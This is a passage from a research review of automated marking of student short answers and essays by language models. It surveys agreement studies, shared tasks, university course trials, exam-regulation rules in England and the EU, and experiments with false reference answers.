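| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Hardy advises readers to consider only the direction of the coefficients, not their size. Even the direction is not fully certain, because although text generators come out behind in all seven versions of the regression, the interval includes zero in four of them.

The comparison also mixes the type of model with the way researchers used it. According to Hardy's table of the eight studies, all of the roughly 320 encoder results came from fine-tuned models, while 490 of the 570 results from text generators came from prompting alone. The regression includes a term for training method, but the data include few fine-tuned text generators, all from two studies. One study supplied 360 of the 570 results, with a median QWK of 0.45. Another study used only GPT-4 and had a median of 0.63, so the results depend a good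 deal on who writes the prompts.

Evidence from ALICE suggests that predicting the next word does not make a model unfit for marking. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders and text generators, and had the text generators score how well each rubric level fitted an answer instead of writing a mark. On questions absent from training, the best text generator scored 69.5 and the best encoder 62.2, on a measure explained below. The text generators were bigger, which may account for some of their lead. Even so, much of Hardy's gap probably comes from the difference between training and prompting.

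The pooled models are also old. The newest are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and the rest include GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a 2019 application of BERT. The meta-analysis is good evidence that prompted models up to about 2025 marked these ten questions worse than encoders trained on them, but it provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Training on marked answers, and marking new questions

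A teacher who has just written a question has no marked answers to train a grader on, so the fairer test for this use is on questions that were not in the grader's training data.

The 2026 shared task at BEA, an annual workshop on language technology in education, tested both situations. Research teams competed to mark German school answers in science and mathematics, which came from an earlier release of ALICE with a rubric for each question. DIPF, the institute that helped to run the task, said in its announcement, *BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring for German* (2026), that systems had to understand the rubrics to succeed. The tracks covered new answers to familiar questions and answers to new questions, each with either two or three mark levels.

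A team from IWM, a German research institute, won the BEA 2026 shared task with fine-tuned Qwen language models. Its system reworked each rubric into checklists and decision trees, added background knowledge and took a vote among several models. IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026) reports first place for both familiar and new questions. The team's leader, Detmar Meurers, concluded that reliable marking needs specific methods and that general AI applications are not enough. His team has an interest in that conclusion, but the organisers reached a similar one. Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*, found that structured systems adapted to the task did best on every track, and that new questions remained a central difficulty.

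Bexte, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ASLAN at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, combined the votes of different kinds of scoring system. Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues (2026), in *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, had a model read marked examples and then write the marking prompt. This gives a prompted grader some of the benefit of training.

Sun and colleagues measured these differences with the larger version of ALICE, holding back 22 of the 112 questions from training. They used macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each mark level, F1 combines how often the grader was right when it awarded that level with the share of answers at that level that it found. Macro-F1 averages the levels equally, so a grader cannot score well by getting only the most common level right.

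| What is marked | Best trained system, familiar questions | Best trained system, new questions | GPT-5-mini, prompted, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the answer meets the question | 76.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Use of the target concepts | 72.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Skills such as reasoning | 71.8 | 65.4 | 59.5 |

The trained systems scored 6 to 13 points lower on new questions, and on concepts they no longer beat a small prompted model. Training is therefore much more useful to an examination board with thousands of answers to the same question than to a teacher with a new question. The test includes only 22 new questions, two of them in physics, so a different selection could easily change these differences.

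The same experiment suggests that the rubric helps a grader more than the reference answer does. When GPT-5-mini saw only the student's answer and the names of the three levels, it scored 43.3 at judging how well answers met the question. Adding the text of the rubric raised this to 64.0. Adding the question and the reference answer as well raised it by only another two points, and lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, from 60.6 to 58.2. A well-written rubric for each level already contains most of what is in the reference answer, so we cannot tell from this result how much a reference answer helps when there is no rubric.

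### Partly correct answers

Average agreement doesn't show which students a grader misjudges. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied this with two Hebrew biology questions about how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. An expert marked 152 students' answers to both questions, using a rubric of ten yes/no criteria. The researchers then counted the criteria on which each of the other markers disagreed with this expert. The other markers were a second expert, a set of BERT-type classifiers trained on answers from 669 earlier students, and three prompted models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5).

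The second expert agreed most closely with the first, followed by the trained classifiers and then the prompted models. With the same ten examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o. Every system did well on answers that met all the criteria or none, and the GPT models beat the trained classifiers on fully correct answers. They did much worse on answers that met about half the criteria. When GPT-4o was given only two examples, it differed from the expert on an average of three or more criteria for answers that met four to six of the ten.

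The second expert was about equally consistent across the whole range of answer quality, so middling answers are not harder for every marker. But that expert had worked with the first on the earlier answers and had a short refresher on the rubric before marking. Few users will give a grader that much preparation.

Deng and colleagues found a similar weakness on SciEntsBank. Their grader, the open model Qwen 2.5-72B, was given the question, the reference answer and the definitions of the labels. Under the five-label scheme, it most often confused "correct" and "partially correct", in both directions, and it was more lenient overall than the human markers. It also often gave "partially correct" to answers that people had labelled "irrelevant". Carla's reply about metal storing cold is the sort of answer that might get this undeserved credit, because it is on topic and uses the right vocabulary.

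These errors also spoil feedback, because a useful hint depends on knowing which point is missing. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) propose reporting such errors with item response theory, a method from student testing. They treat the grader as the test-taker, estimating an ability for each grader and a difficulty for each answer. This separates graders that fail on a few hard answers from graders that fail on ordinary ones, which a single average cannot do.

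### Moving from one dataset to another

In *S-GRADES*, Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026) gathered 14 datasets of essays and short answers and tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on them with six styles of prompt. On the short-answer datasets with numerical marks, each model's average QWK was between 0.34 and 0.43. Mohler was the hardest of these datasets. Seuti and Ray Choudhury attribute this to its very short answers, which leave a lot unstated.

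Those averages are low partly because the published prompt templates have no slot for the reference answer or the question's own rubric. The templates contain the question, the student's response, the range of marks and generic advice, such as giving partial credit for a correct number without an explanation. Some prompt styles add marked examples from the same dataset, which can convey part of the standard. S-GRADES is therefore closer to a test of marking without a reference answer than of marking with one.

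Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested whether marked examples transfer between datasets by taking the five in the prompt from a different dataset. With examples from ASAP-SAS, QWK on a set of English writing tasks by Chinese school students fell by 13% for GPT-4o mini, 17% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Transfer between two essay collections was far less predictable, with QWK rising by 9% for Gemini and falling by 96% for Llama, to little better than chance. The researchers drew the borrowed examples only once, so an unlucky selection could explain some of these changes. Even so, a prompt that works on one set of questions needs checking on the next.

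Marked examples from the same dataset can also lower agreement with human markers. On a set of engineering answers, Gemini had a QWK of −0.20 with five marked examples and 0.26 with general rules.

### Results from newer models

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TeachGrade*, tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,504 answers from ASAP-SAS. It is a low-cost model that was current in August 2026. ASAP-SAS comes with two sets of human marks, and when prompted directly the model had an average QWK of 0.53 against one set and 0.51 against the other. These scores are in the same range as those of the prompted models in Hardy's meta-analysis and well below those of the trained encoders, whose median was above 0.70 in most of the studies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran without extended reasoning and is far from the strongest model of late 2026, so a stronger model may do considerably better.

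Yan and colleagues built TeachGrade, a middle ground between prompting and training. It leaves the model unchanged but gives it 20 answers marked by a teacher. The model uses these to write general rules about how the teacher awards partial credit and to build a bank of marked steps. To mark a new answer, the grader makes a rough first judgment, uses it to find steps in the bank at a similar stage of completion, and then marks the answer again without seeing its first marks. This raised QWK on ASAP-SAS by only about 0.02.

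TeachGrade helped much more on 3,829 answers to Chinese examination questions, raising average QWK across 12 tasks from 0.75 to 0.85. On four of those tasks, Yan and colleagues also tried the simpler method of pasting five marked answers into the prompt. Average QWK on the four was 0.71 with direct prompting, 0.73 with five pasted answers, 0.76 with five answers chosen for their similarity, and 0.80 with TeachGrade. The pasted answers raised agreement in mathematics and English but lowered it in physics and politics. TeachGrade helped less with a stronger starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, raising the average across the 12 tasks from 0.81 with direct prompting to 0.85.

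Elsewhere, GPT-5 already agrees with human markers almost as closely as they agree with each other. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that on state mathematics tests marked mostly from 0 to 4, GPT-5 gave exactly the human mark 83.9% of the time and had a QWK of 0.951. Correlations between human markers on such tests are 0.95 to 0.97. GPT-5 Mini had a QWK of 0.874. Claude Sonnet 4 had a QWK of 0.808 but gave exactly the human mark on only 53.9% of answers.

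The gap between 0.51 and 0.951 reflects differences in the questions as well as the models. A mathematics answer often has a definite result and recognisable steps, while a correct reading answer about Rose's character can be worded in many ways, and a single phrase can make it wrong. The spread of marks also differs between the two datasets, which by itself affects QWK. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the agreement to expect on a new biology course.

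### What marked answers from the past leave out

The older datasets and their marks have been online for more than a decade, and developers may have trained models on them. Such training would normally raise a model's agreement with human markers, so it is unlikely to explain the poor results on ASAP-SAS. If a model suddenly did well there, however, it could be hard to tell whether it had learned to mark or had memorised the marks. S-GRADES keeps its test marks on a private server, but the original data for most of its 14 collections are public. ALICE is newer, but its answers and marks are now public too, so future models may have trained on them.

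Treating one set of human marks as the truth also limits how small a difference these studies can detect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's QWK on ASAP-SAS changed by 0.018 depending on which of the two sets of human marks Yan and colleagues used. The gain from TeachGrade was 0.022 with either set, so the improvement is consistent but barely larger than the effect of changing the marker. When a dataset has only one label for each answer, this check is impossible, and a grader that correctly disagreed with a mistaken label would be marked wrong.

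The students in these datasets finished their work long ago, so they could not query a mark, try again after a hint or adjust their writing to please a grader, and the grader's marks did not affect anyone's result. The tests also check only the mark and ignore any feedback. If a grader awarded Ben the right 2 marks and then told him that both spoons were at the same temperature, it would still count as a success on every measure of agreement.

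## Marking in real courses and public examinations

*LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education* (Grévisse, 2024) describes how two models re-marked 2,288 short written answers by medical students at the University of Luxembourg. The answers came from exams that counted towards course results, and covered 82 questions in 12 courses. Their median length was 190 characters, and most were in French or English, with a few in German. The models were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long superseded. They received the question, the teacher's sample solution or rubric, the student's answer and the marks available. The courses had set 196 such questions over the period, but more than half had no solution or rubric on file, so Grévisse could not use them.

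One teacher had marked each answer, usually the person who wrote the question. The teachers and Gemini both awarded 68% of the available marks on average, while GPT-4 awarded 65%. Gemini was closer to the teachers' average, but it differed from the teacher by more than half the available marks on 215 answers (9%), compared with 122 (5%) for GPT-4. When GPT-4 gave full marks, the teacher had done the same 91% of the time, compared with 72% for Gemini. No second teacher marked the answers, so we cannot tell how often two teachers would have differed this much.

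### Harshness and disagreement

If a grader is equally harsh or generous to everyone, a teacher can correct its marks by raising or lowering them all by the same amount. This doesn't help when the grader disagrees with the teacher about which answers are better, for example by giving Ben 3 and Asha 2 on the spoon question.

The two kinds of error can be separated with a short formula. Let $b$ be the average difference between the grader's marks and the human marks, which statisticians call bias, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of those differences. Then

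$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s^2$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. Subtracting $b$ from every mark removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) report enough detail to do this calculation in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*. They used 67 projects from a master's course in psychology at an Italian university. Each student wrote a proposal of 2,500 to 3,000 words for an original way to improve people's well-being. Two teachers had marked each project out of a total of 30 for coherence, originality, pertinence and feasibility. Five models each marked every project three times from a prompt that set out the four criteria. An original proposal has no single correct answer, so the models marked with a rubric and no reference answer.

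| Grader | Average difference from human mark | RMSE | RMSE after removing the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.80 | 3.64 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.60 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4 | +1.38 | 2.73 | 2.36 |
| DeepSeek Prover V2 | +0.45 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | −0.71 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| The class average for every project | 0 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

Claude looks much less accurate than DeepSeek, but the two are almost identical once we subtract each model's average difference from the teachers' marks. All five models did worse than simply giving every project the class average of 26.3. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) against the human marks ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. DeepSeek Prover V2, which was built to prove mathematical theorems, had the smallest bias. Its average was close to the teachers' even though its marks had almost no relation to theirs.

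The human marks may partly explain the poor agreement between the models and the teachers. They were bunched near the top of the scale, with a median of 6 out of 6 for pertinence. The university kept no record of which teacher gave which mark, so Gaggioli and colleagues could not calculate how well the teachers agreed with each other. The sample is also small enough that a true correlation of about 0.2 could easily have produced a result near zero. But Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every project full marks for pertinence, and all five models ranked the projects differently from one run to the next, which limited how closely they could agree with the teachers.

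Correcting a grader's harshness requires some human marking to estimate how much lower its marks are. In the Italian course, 20 projects marked by both a teacher and the grader would have been enough to estimate this difference to within about one mark. The estimate might not apply to another course. In Luxembourg, GPT-4 was harsher than the teachers overall but more generous in two courses, one on blood and the immune system and one on lung disease.

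GPT-4's harshness also varied within the set of answers. It gave a median of a third of the marks to answers that the teacher had scored at zero, so raising every mark would have made those errors worse. Where the two marks differed by more than half the marks available, Grévisse showed GPT-4 the teacher's mark and asked it to explain the difference or revise its own mark. It revised its mark on 100 of the 122 answers. Its original marks on those 100 had been too high about as much as too low, so the average difference was almost exactly zero and no constant correction would have helped.

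### Training a model to mark like a person

Universities might try to fix such disagreements by showing the model how their own staff mark. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, using 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a British university. They chose the essays from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and each came with a log of how the student had researched and written it.

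The study used two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, in four set-ups. In the first, the model had only the essay and the rubric. In the second, it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. The third and fourth also supplied human marks, and one of these included the marker's written feedback. This "training" took place only through prompts, so the models themselves did not change.

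Supplying the human marks made little difference. The models' average marks in those set-ups were still about 2 to 5 above the human average of 66. Across all the set-ups, the models' marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The average also depended heavily on how the researchers ran the chat. With the same rubric and essays, GPT-5.1's average was 3.6 marks below the human average in the first set-up and 7.3 above it when it marked all the essays in one chat. That difference of about 11 marks is more than the width of a British degree class. A correction for harshness would therefore be valid only for the exact set-up used to measure it.

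Kay and colleagues describe the main problem as compression of the models' marks towards the middle. The models' predicted mark rose by only 0.038 for each extra mark from the human marker. It was about 66 for an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 for one with a human mark of 80. They conclude that the models broadly recognised better and weaker essays but did not separate them clearly enough.

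A slope of 0.038 gives that conclusion little support. If compression were the whole problem, a university could stretch the marks back out, but it would have to multiply the differences between essays by about 26, which would also multiply the random variation. GPT-4o's overall mark for the same essay typically varied by about 1.5 marks across five runs, which would become almost 40 after stretching. The models' marks had between 28% and 76% of the human spread, depending on the model, set-up and criterion, which together with the slope implies a correlation with human marks of roughly 0.05 to 0.14. GPT-4o's overall marks were also very consistent across the five runs, with a reliability of 0.97. It seems to have ranked the essays in a stable order, and that order had little to do with the human marker's.

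Some of the gap may come from the human marks. Each essay had only one marker, so some of the highest and lowest marks were probably lucky or unlucky, and a second human marker would also have tended to mark those essays closer to the middle. Under the model of marking error used to derive the accuracy limit, even a perfect grader's slope would equal the reliability of the human marks, so that reliability would have to be about 0.04 to explain a slope of 0.038 entirely. The Durham physics essays had a reliability that low, but such a low value is less likely for essays chosen to cover a wide range. Kay and colleagues recommend that future studies compare models with a consensus of several markers.

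Errors on individual criteria were also larger than the totals showed. On average, GPT-4o gave 16 marks too many for content when it marked in a single chat, and 8 too few for presentation when it had only the essay and rubric. For organisation, individual marks ranged from 37 too low to 40 too high. Kay and colleagues had hoped that models might give students a rough practice mark, but they advise against even that use.

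### Short answers, long essays and reasoning

Models came closer to human marks on short answers from a university sustainability course. Emirtekin and Ozarslan (2026), in *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 with human markers on 232 answers. The markers agreed on a mark for each answer, using a rubric based on Bloom's taxonomy, which orders thinking from remembering facts to evaluating and creating. QWK for the total marks was between 0.585 and 0.640. Agreement between models and human markers was lower on criteria that called for more complex thinking, and notably low on the highest-level skills.

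Human inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. The reliability of the human marks was between 0.667 and 0.800. Even at the lower figure, a perfect grader would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.82 with those marks, while the four models reached about 0.66. The models' correlations were within 0.01 of each other, so choosing a different one of the four would have changed little.

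In the results from Luxembourg, Italy and Britain, the models generally grade best on short answers with a definite key, especially answers that are completely right. Partly correct answers are harder to grade, and long pieces of work that call for judgement are harder still. Yeadon and colleagues likewise found large differences between types of physics assessment. In an exception to this pattern, Kay and colleagues were surprised to find that the models' average marks were closer to the human ones on the reflective criteria, such as how students justified their research strategy, than on content.

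We can't tell from these studies how much of the pattern is due to the type of question, because the studies differed in other ways too. The short medical answers had a reference answer, while the Italian projects did not. The studies also used different models, and people mark essays less consistently than short factual answers. Emirtekin and Ozarslan avoid some of these problems by comparing criteria within one course, but they had only 232 answers. Course studies are usually this small, and researchers rarely repeat one with the next year's class. The newest model in the four studies, GPT-5.1 Instant, is about a year old, so the studies give no direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

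Other studies have also found low agreement on essays. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. It records QWK for 38 of them, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. Many fell below 0.70, which testing researchers often treat as the minimum for automated scoring. Results also varied widely within studies. In one, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays.

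Li and colleagues did not calculate an average because some studies reported only their best result while others gave the full range. They noticed that agreement tended to be higher on standard datasets than on smaller sets of classroom writing. They didn't test this formally, but it is a reason for a teacher to expect less agreement than on the standard datasets. Agreement also tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and example essays.

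This research is only loosely related to marking against a reference answer. The essays were language-learning tasks in 55 of the 65 studies and tested knowledge of a subject in only seven. A grader could be good at judging vocabulary and organisation and still accept a wrong answer, such as Carla's claim that metal stores cold.

### Automated marking in public examinations

Texas has used an automated scoring engine to mark written answers in its STAAR school tests since the 2023–24 school year. The Texas Education Agency trained the engine on about 3,000 answers that people had already marked, and said it was different from generative AI such as ChatGPT. The agency said people would re-mark about a quarter of the answers, including those the engine scored with low confidence.

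In Massachusetts, automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays in the state's 2025 MCAS tests. The problem came to light because a teacher could read her pupils' essays alongside their marks and saw that the two did not match. Errors in so few essays would hardly change a statewide agreement figure, which means a scoring system can look accurate overall while failing badly for particular students.

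News reports often call all such systems "AI", which hides important differences between them. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, compares four types. In the oldest type, designers choose which features of an answer to measure, and the system learns from marked answers how to weigh them.

| Property | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked answers | Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | Prompted language model |
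|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully explain a mark | yes | no | no | no |
| The same answer always gets the same mark | yes | yes | not necessarily | not necessarily |
| Developers can specify all the training data | yes | yes | no | no |
| May learn bias from human marking | yes | yes | yes | no |
| May have bias from other training data | no | no | yes | yes |

The older engines come out better in the table on transparency and consistency. The "no" for human bias in the last column holds only if the prompt contains no marked examples. A teacher who pastes in 20 marked answers may pass on a preference for neat phrasing along with the marking standard.

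Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. An exam board would need evidence for its own questions and candidates. Besides agreement with human marks, the board would need to check, for example, that the system worked equally well for different groups of students. Gathering this evidence is easiest to justify for exams that reuse similar questions each year, since the board can spread the cost.

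Exam boards and their suppliers publish little evidence of this kind. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marking agreed with carefully checked human marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses. If there were 50,000 responses, up to 4,500 AI marks would have differed from the human ones. The system sent answers to a person when its confidence was low, and kept a record of each decision. The association, which represents the digital assessment industry, does not name the project or the type of system used. It also doesn't give results for individual questions or the number of marks each was worth, so the 91% is hard to interpret. If the figure leaves out the answers that went to a person, it also doesn't measure agreement on the hardest cases.

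### The rules in December 2026

In England, AI is not allowed to be the only marker of work that counts towards a regulated qualification, such as a GCSE or A level. Ofqual wrote to exam boards to confirm this in September 2023. Its policy paper (Ofqual, 2024) explains that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking could be unfair because of the risk of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks. Williamson describes the ban as applying to AI as the "sole or primary marker", which also seems to rule out AI doing most of the marking with a person in a minor role.

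The rule rests partly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains. Gateway, an exam board, tells its schools and colleges that the ban also applies when they mark the work themselves. The ban does not cover systems that follow fixed marking rules set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond them, because Ofqual does not count these as AI. The hand-written patterns that Sukkarieh and colleagues used for biology answers would probably be exempt, but a prompted language model would not.

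Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. The new version puts more emphasis on innovation and growth, but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the announcement reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The ban on AI as a sole marker therefore still stood in December 2026.

Appeals are one obstacle to using AI as the primary marker. Students in England can challenge a mark and ask for a second human review. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January that this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. He also argued that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. A language model can produce an explanation when asked, but the explanation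 may not describe how it reached the mark.

Ofqual allows AI to support human markers, for example by checking their marks. Williamson sets out several ways to divide the work. AI could flag unusual answers, or give a second mark that an exam board compares with the first. If the rules ever allowed AI to mark first, people could re-mark all the answers, re-mark a sample, or just monitor the overall statistics. The more answers people re-mark, the less time the board saves. Ofqual has not settled how much human involvement is enough.

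A model that checks human marks should not see them first. Grévisse ran a second version of GPT-4 with the teacher's mark in the prompt, and the median difference between its marks and the teacher's fell from 17% of the available marks to zero. Such close agreement doesn't help if the model is copying the teacher's mark, because it will then miss the teacher's mistakes. Human reviewers who see the AI's mark before choosing their own could be influenced in the same way.

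The EU AI Act allows automated marking but classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy testing. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that this date covers education.

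The European category is wider than Ofqual's ban because it includes systems whose results steer a student's learning. A tutor that marks practice questions and chooses what comes next could therefore be high-risk even if its marks never count towards a qualification. But the Act also exempts some supporting uses, which makes the category narrower than the ban in that respect. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that checks, after a teacher has finished marking, whether the marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.

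## Experiments that remove or falsify the reference answer

Agreement with human markers shows how often a grader is right, but not whether it used the reference answer. A grader that gives Asha 3 marks may have compared her answer with the reference, or it may have relied on physics it learned in training. Researchers can test this by removing or falsifying the reference while keeping the students' answers the same. If the marks barely change without the reference, the grader was relying mostly on its training. If the marks change to fit a false reference, the grader was relying on the reference.

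Suppose a teacher's key for the spoon question wrongly listed the metal spoon as colder. Asha's true answer would then contradict the key, and Carla's false answer would match it. A grader could respond in four ways.

| What the grader does | Asha (true, contradicts the key) | Carla (false, matches the key) | Verdicts that follow the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the key | reject | accept | 100% |
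| Follows its own knowledge | accept | reject | 0% |
| Accepts only what both support | reject | reject | 50% |
| Accepts what either supports | accept | accept | 50% |

An experiment needs both kinds of answer to tell these apart. If all the answers are like Asha's, a grader that follows the key looks the same as one that accepts only what both support, because each rejects them.

### School and textbook physics

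Yeadon and colleagues used 1,151 physics questions, 350 from GCSE papers, 370 from A-level papers and 431 from university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. Three people from Durham University marked one answer to each question. They saw the question and the reference answer but not the official mark scheme, and their majority vote served as the correct mark. Five models marked the same answers under three conditions: blind (without the reference answer), with the reference answer, and with a false one. The researchers also averaged the five models' marks and called the result a committee.

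The researchers made the false solutions by having DeepSeek-V3.2 change each true solution in one of five ways. It could change the answer by a factor of ten, flip its sign, double the main number, replace zero with another value or pick a different multiple-choice option. The layout stayed the same.

| Grader | Blind | With the solution | With a false solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
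| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

The figures are fractional MAE, the average error as a share of the marks available. The true solution helped every model, but the choice of model mattered as much. Gemini marked more accurately without a solution than DeepSeek or Grok did with the true one. The false solution raised errors to between two and three and a half times their level without a solution.

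The three people differed from their own majority vote by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.083 for the committee, but this comparison favors the people because their marks decided the vote. When two people agree and the third differs from them by $d$, the average distance from the vote is $d/3$, while the average distance between pairs of people is $2d/3$. Pairs of these markers therefore differed by about 0.10 on average. A fourth person, with no say in the vote, would probably have differed from it by between 0.05 and 0.10. With the solution, the committee and Claude on its own were both in that range.

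GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 answers, because Durham does not teach these questions and so had no student answers. Yeadon and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how well the models would mark real students' work. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because each condition used the same answers.

### Which mistakes the solution corrects

The human markers gave full marks to 652 of the 1,151 answers. On those, the committee's error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it, so the solution did not help the committee recognise fully correct answers. All the improvement came from the other 499 answers, where the error fell from about 0.19 to 0.08, calculated from these figures.

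When grading without the reference solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human had marked zero, compared with only two when they had the solution. One of the 13 answers was to a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 left out atmospheric pressure and gave about 4.2 million newtons, when the correct figure was 28 million. The number had a sensible form and the right units, and all five models accepted it.

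The opposite error became slightly more common. Without the solution, the models all gave no marks to nine answers that deserved full marks, and with it this rose to twelve. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one. The solution was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361. They also rejected reasonable estimates of how many books a library could hold, and sound explanations in unexpected words. A reference answer doesn't specify how far an acceptable answer may differ from it.

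The prompt may have contributed to this. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied a solution, they also told the models to be strict about what earns credit, an instruction missing from the blind prompt for these questions. The true and false solutions came with identical prompts, so the wording cannot explain the harm from the false ones.

When the models graded against a false solution, the 652 answers that deserved full marks lost between 29% and 60% of their marks on average, depending on the model. On five multi-mark questions, all five models gave zero to an answer with sound working that deserved full marks.

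The ranking of the answers changed much less. The committee's Spearman correlation with the human marks was 0.85 blind, 0.89 with the solution and 0.77 with a false solution. Correct answers lost only part of their credit on average and most wrong answers were still marked wrong, so better answers still tended to score higher. A teacher who checked only whether the strongest students were near the top might not notice that the key was wrong.

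### Exams, essays and plots

The models had to mark the answers to 771 questions from Durham's own exams blind. GPT-3.5 wrote 355 of the answers and GPT-4 wrote 416, and the person who had set each question also marked the answer. The committee's error was 0.216 and its Spearman correlation was 0.70, both clearly worse than for blind marking of the school and textbook questions. The exam questions were longer, mostly worth 3 to 6 marks, and errors tended to rise with the marks available. Each answer also had only one human marker, which may have lowered the correlation further. Because the models never marked these answers with the official solutions, the experiment cannot show how much the solutions would have helped.

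The essays had no single correct answer that could be given to the models. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics, and the final comparison used 55 scripts. The models marked the scripts blind, then with a guidance scheme that listed relevant content, and then with the scheme and five example scripts with their human marks.

| Condition | Average AI mark | Committee's average error | Committee's Spearman correlation |
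|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| With the scheme | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| With the scheme and examples | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The human average was 66.3, and two human markers typically differed by 6.8. The examples therefore brought the committee closer to the human average for each script than the human markers were to each other, without any sign that the models had become better at telling good essays from weak ones. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models learned where marks usually fall. The human marks on the examples support this. Averaged over the five markers, they ran only from 61 at the 5th percentile to 71 at the 95th, so giving every script 67 would produce an average error of a little over two, which is smaller than the committee's.

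The near-zero correlations are only weak evidence against the models, because the human markers barely agreed on how to rank the scripts and even a perfect grader could have reached a correlation of only about 0.4. The essay results mainly show that this task could not establish whether the humans or the models were marking well.

The result was the opposite for scientific plots. Students and AI models had produced 100 sets of 14 plots for a laboratory course, and people scored each plot from 0 to 5 for correctness and clarity. There was no reference plot or detailed mark scheme. The three models that could read images ranked the sets much as people did, with Spearman correlations from 0.84 to 0.91. Gemini's average error was 4.2 marks out of 70, while pairs of people differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks.

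A grader can evidently manage without a reference answer when good work has visible features such as sensible axes, labels and units. But ranking was also easy in this test, because students' sets averaged 64.3 out of 70 and AI-generated sets 40.7. A grader that only separated the two groups would have put many of the sets in the right order.

### False references for familiar facts

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, used both answers like Asha's and answers like Carla's. They took short factual questions from four datasets: about 1,000 each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Each question had a true reference and a false one, and GPT-4o wrote a sentence to match each. Thirteen graders then judged both sentences against both references.

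A verdict counted as accurate if it followed the reference supplied, whether or not that reference was true. Let $P_{rc}$ be the share of answers that the grader accepted when it had reference $r$ and the answer matched reference $c$, with $o$ for the original reference and $s$ for the swapped one. Under each reference, half of the answers matched it and half did not, so the two accuracies are

$$\text{ACC}^o = \frac{P_{oo} + (1 - P_{os})}{2}, \qquad \text{ACC}^s = \frac{P_{ss} + (1 - P_{so})}{2}$$

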